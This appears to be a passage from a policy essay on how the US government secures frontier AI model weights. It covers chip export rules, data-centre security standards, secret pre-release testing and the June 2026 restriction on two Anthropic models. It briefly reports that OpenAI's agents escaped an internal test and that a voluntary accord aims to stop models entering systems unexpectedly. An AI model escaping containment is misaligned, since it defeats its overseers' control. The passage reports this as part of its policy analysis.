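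The Pentagon already grades contractors' security from level 1 to level 3. Level 2 consists of 110 requirements from a NIST list, and a company that lies about meeting them may have to pay three times the government's loss. The Pentagon's rules are the only ones in the table with numbered levels, but they protect the government's information rather than a developer's weights. A developer could also keep the government's copy of a model on a well-guarded network and leave its commercial copy where it was, in which case a thief would target the commercial copy.

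Export licences could require good security at foreign sites. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was also meant to give advanced chips and models to countries and companies that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Rescinding it removed both the control on weights and a scheme for approving foreign data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

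The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), focuses on who uses the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will supply more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Exporters must obtain evidence of how the data centre checks its customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control still applies after delivery, so a data centre that takes on new Chinese customers may need permission for chips it already has.

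The rule makes stolen weights slightly less useful, because a Chinese thief would find it harder to rent the chips to run them. But a 2-terabyte model needs at least 25 H100s, so 760 H100s would still run about 30 copies. The rule's main provisions do not cover how well a foreign site protects an American tenant's weights.

The restriction on remote access may also be hard to enforce. The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Courts may ask why the department no longer thinks it needs that bill. The department has also screened buyers poorly. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a New York Times investigation that found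 the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them, including some with ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military.

Congress may soon tighten hardware controls further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. As reported, the bills aim to limit China's supply of this hardware, not to set a standard for protecting American models.

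Conditions on public money can be strict because the recipient agrees to them in advance. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, companies that take subsidies for chip factories must not greatly expand advanced production in China for ten years, and the government can reclaim the whole subsidy if they do. A January 2025 order by President Biden similarly required companies building AI data centres on federal land to follow security standards for any model weights they kept there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

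On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Neenan (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* that new data centres will need plans to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power sources. Congress was therefore willing to attach a condition to new data centres, but the reported condition protects household electricity bills rather than model weights.

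*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a much stronger condition, that a company accept regulation before it could assemble enough advanced chips for a frontier training run. Developers would begin by telling the government how they protect their weights. Over time the government would turn this into stricter, codified requirements, for which Belfield points to RAND's security levels. Auditors would inspect the largest data centres. No developer could ignore the threat of losing access to chips, but the officials who controlled that access could also stop a company from doing its main work.

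### The accord and the secret framework

At the December meeting, the six signatories of the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 also committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Among other things, the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

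That could help prevent another incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it does little to stop spies. As described, the accord also leaves each company to write its own standards and hire its own auditor.

The unpublished framework for testing models before release is even harder to assess. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to join or the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

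Semafor gives reasons for and against keeping tests of AI models secret. Secret tests don't inspire much confidence when the public can see how regulators approve medicines and test cars. But nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe, so there may be little to hide. Early access may mainly be useful for showing the government what new models can do in hacking and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

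Keeping the rules secret also favours large developers, because a company that has read them can plan its model and release date around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for the rules to be published.

### Whether to make a data-centre standard binding

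Neither the laws nor the voluntary measures set a common minimum security standard for data centres that hold frontier weights. A binding standard would, and every domestic developer would bear the cost at the same time. It could also cover work done before release. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that regulators concentrate on how companies release models and give too little attention to how they deploy and contain them. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

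The American electricity industry shows how quickly a physical security standard can be introduced. In March 2014, 11 months after the attack on the Metcalf substation, the federal energy regulator gave the industry 90 days to draft one. The regulator approved the standard that November, and it took effect in October 2015. Grid companies have to identify the substations whose loss could destabilise a wide area, get an outside party to check their assessment and protect those sites. The industry already had a regulator and an official body for writing standards. AI developers have neither, so the same process would probably take longer.

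Critics of binding standards worry that companies will aim to pass the audit instead of stopping attackers. The American retailer Target passed an audit against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, thieves began copying the details of some 40 million cards from its tills. The audit may still have prevented other attacks, but passing it did not mean Target was safe.

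Rules also become outdated. Many standards used to require staff to change their passwords regularly, which led people to choose weak and predictable ones. NIST advised against the practice in 2017, but some organisations required it for years afterwards. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar problem. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall below the threshold in California's law and only just above the EU's.

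The third objection is that security slows research, which could help foreign rivals not bound by such a rule. The delay would be tolerable at SL3, but no developer could yet meet SL5.

A regulator could reduce the first two problems by specifying the attacker a site must withstand rather than the equipment it must install. Expert teams would then test the site by trying to break in. The US nuclear regulator does this at power stations, where a trained team stages a mock attack at least once every three years. An AI regulator would first need an agreed test for data centres and the willingness to close a site that failed. Once it has both, there is a good case for requiring frontier developers to reach something like SL3. A law requiring SL5 now would either stop frontier work or go unenforced.

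### The June bar on two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government took a much stronger measure than any of these fines. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

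Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* gives two reported reasons for the order: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could sometimes get round the safeguards on public ones. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. For the two weeks before that, Anthropic apparently needed a licence to let some of its staff use the model. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order, with tighter safeguards.

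Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski said this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Until then, officials had generally not treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. The department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

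The ban may have prevented some foreign misuse, but it did nothing to protect the weights from theft. It also took the models away from people who were using them to find and fix flaws. Homeland Security News Wire argues that this wasted part of the short period when defenders had better tools than attackers. Without published criteria, outsiders can't judge whether the danger justified the ban or whether Fable's new safeguards removed that danger.

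Such a power may also increase the number of frontier models that need protection. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS signals less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally, built its own satellite system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect some governments to respond similarly to the June bar by trying to build their own AI. Most could not afford to keep up with the frontier, but each serious attempt would create another set of weights that spies could steal.

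### What the state gains

The executive order of 2 June states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence to release a model. The Commerce Department acted ten days later under a different law, so it did not formally breach the order. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as an involuntary licensing regime in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the political left.

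Both cite the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which came next. On 26 June OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI may have agreed that the model needed care, so this doesn't prove that it complied out of fear. But after seeing two of Anthropic's models go offline, a developer would find it hard to treat such a request as optional.

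Security help can increase this leverage. If a developer relied on an agency to vet its staff, officials in a dispute with the company could withdraw approval from the people who run its most protected systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies in the voluntary programme may face probing questions about their models' design and training data. A company that refused government help would keep those details to itself, but a foreign intelligence service could steal from it more easily.

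The state also gets access to the models. Just Security points out that the June order does not specify what happens to that access after the government's 30 days with a covered model. An agency that tests a model's hacking abilities may want to keep using them.

The Center for American Progress fears that a president could use secret control over releases to favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. However, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a supply chain risk, so even a justified restriction could look like punishment. Clear public rules would protect the company from abuse and would also protect the government from that suspicion.

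Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. He argued that this could be safer and more legitimate than a race between companies or states. There would be fewer sites to protect and less reason to cut corners to beat a rival. But if the project's leaders misused the models, no independent developer would have a comparable system to detect or resist the abuse. Tighter security would also make it harder for outsiders to learn what was happening inside the sites.

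### Proposed safeguards and their limits

The easiest improvement would be to publish the criteria for which models are covered. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but telling developers whether they face review through a public measure of a model's ability or computing power. Developers could then plan ahead without learning how to cheat on the tests. But the public measure would need frequent revision, and a developer might keep a dangerous model just below the threshold to avoid review.

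The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Each of these checks has weaknesses. A 30-day limit would not have shortened the 19-day loss of Fable. Disclosure could reveal a flaw that attackers might exploit, so officials would need to withhold some details, and they might withhold too much.

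Judges have little room to intervene because the export control law exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the law, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security. Congress could remove the exemption and let judges see secret evidence and rule within days. Even then, a company that depended on the government for contracts or chips might not sue.

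An override by Congress would be even slower. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. It has to pass a law, and if the president vetoes that law, Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. If the power instead expired unless Congress renewed it, the president would have to persuade Congress to keep it.

Congress also needs information to check how the government uses these powers. According to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, President Trump has directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their work, and to work with the White House on those requests. Several frontier developers have Pentagon contracts, so the White House could influence what they tell the committees that are supposed to supervise it.

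Two bills would rely more on disclosure and outside auditors. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the other, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so California could still set stricter rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.
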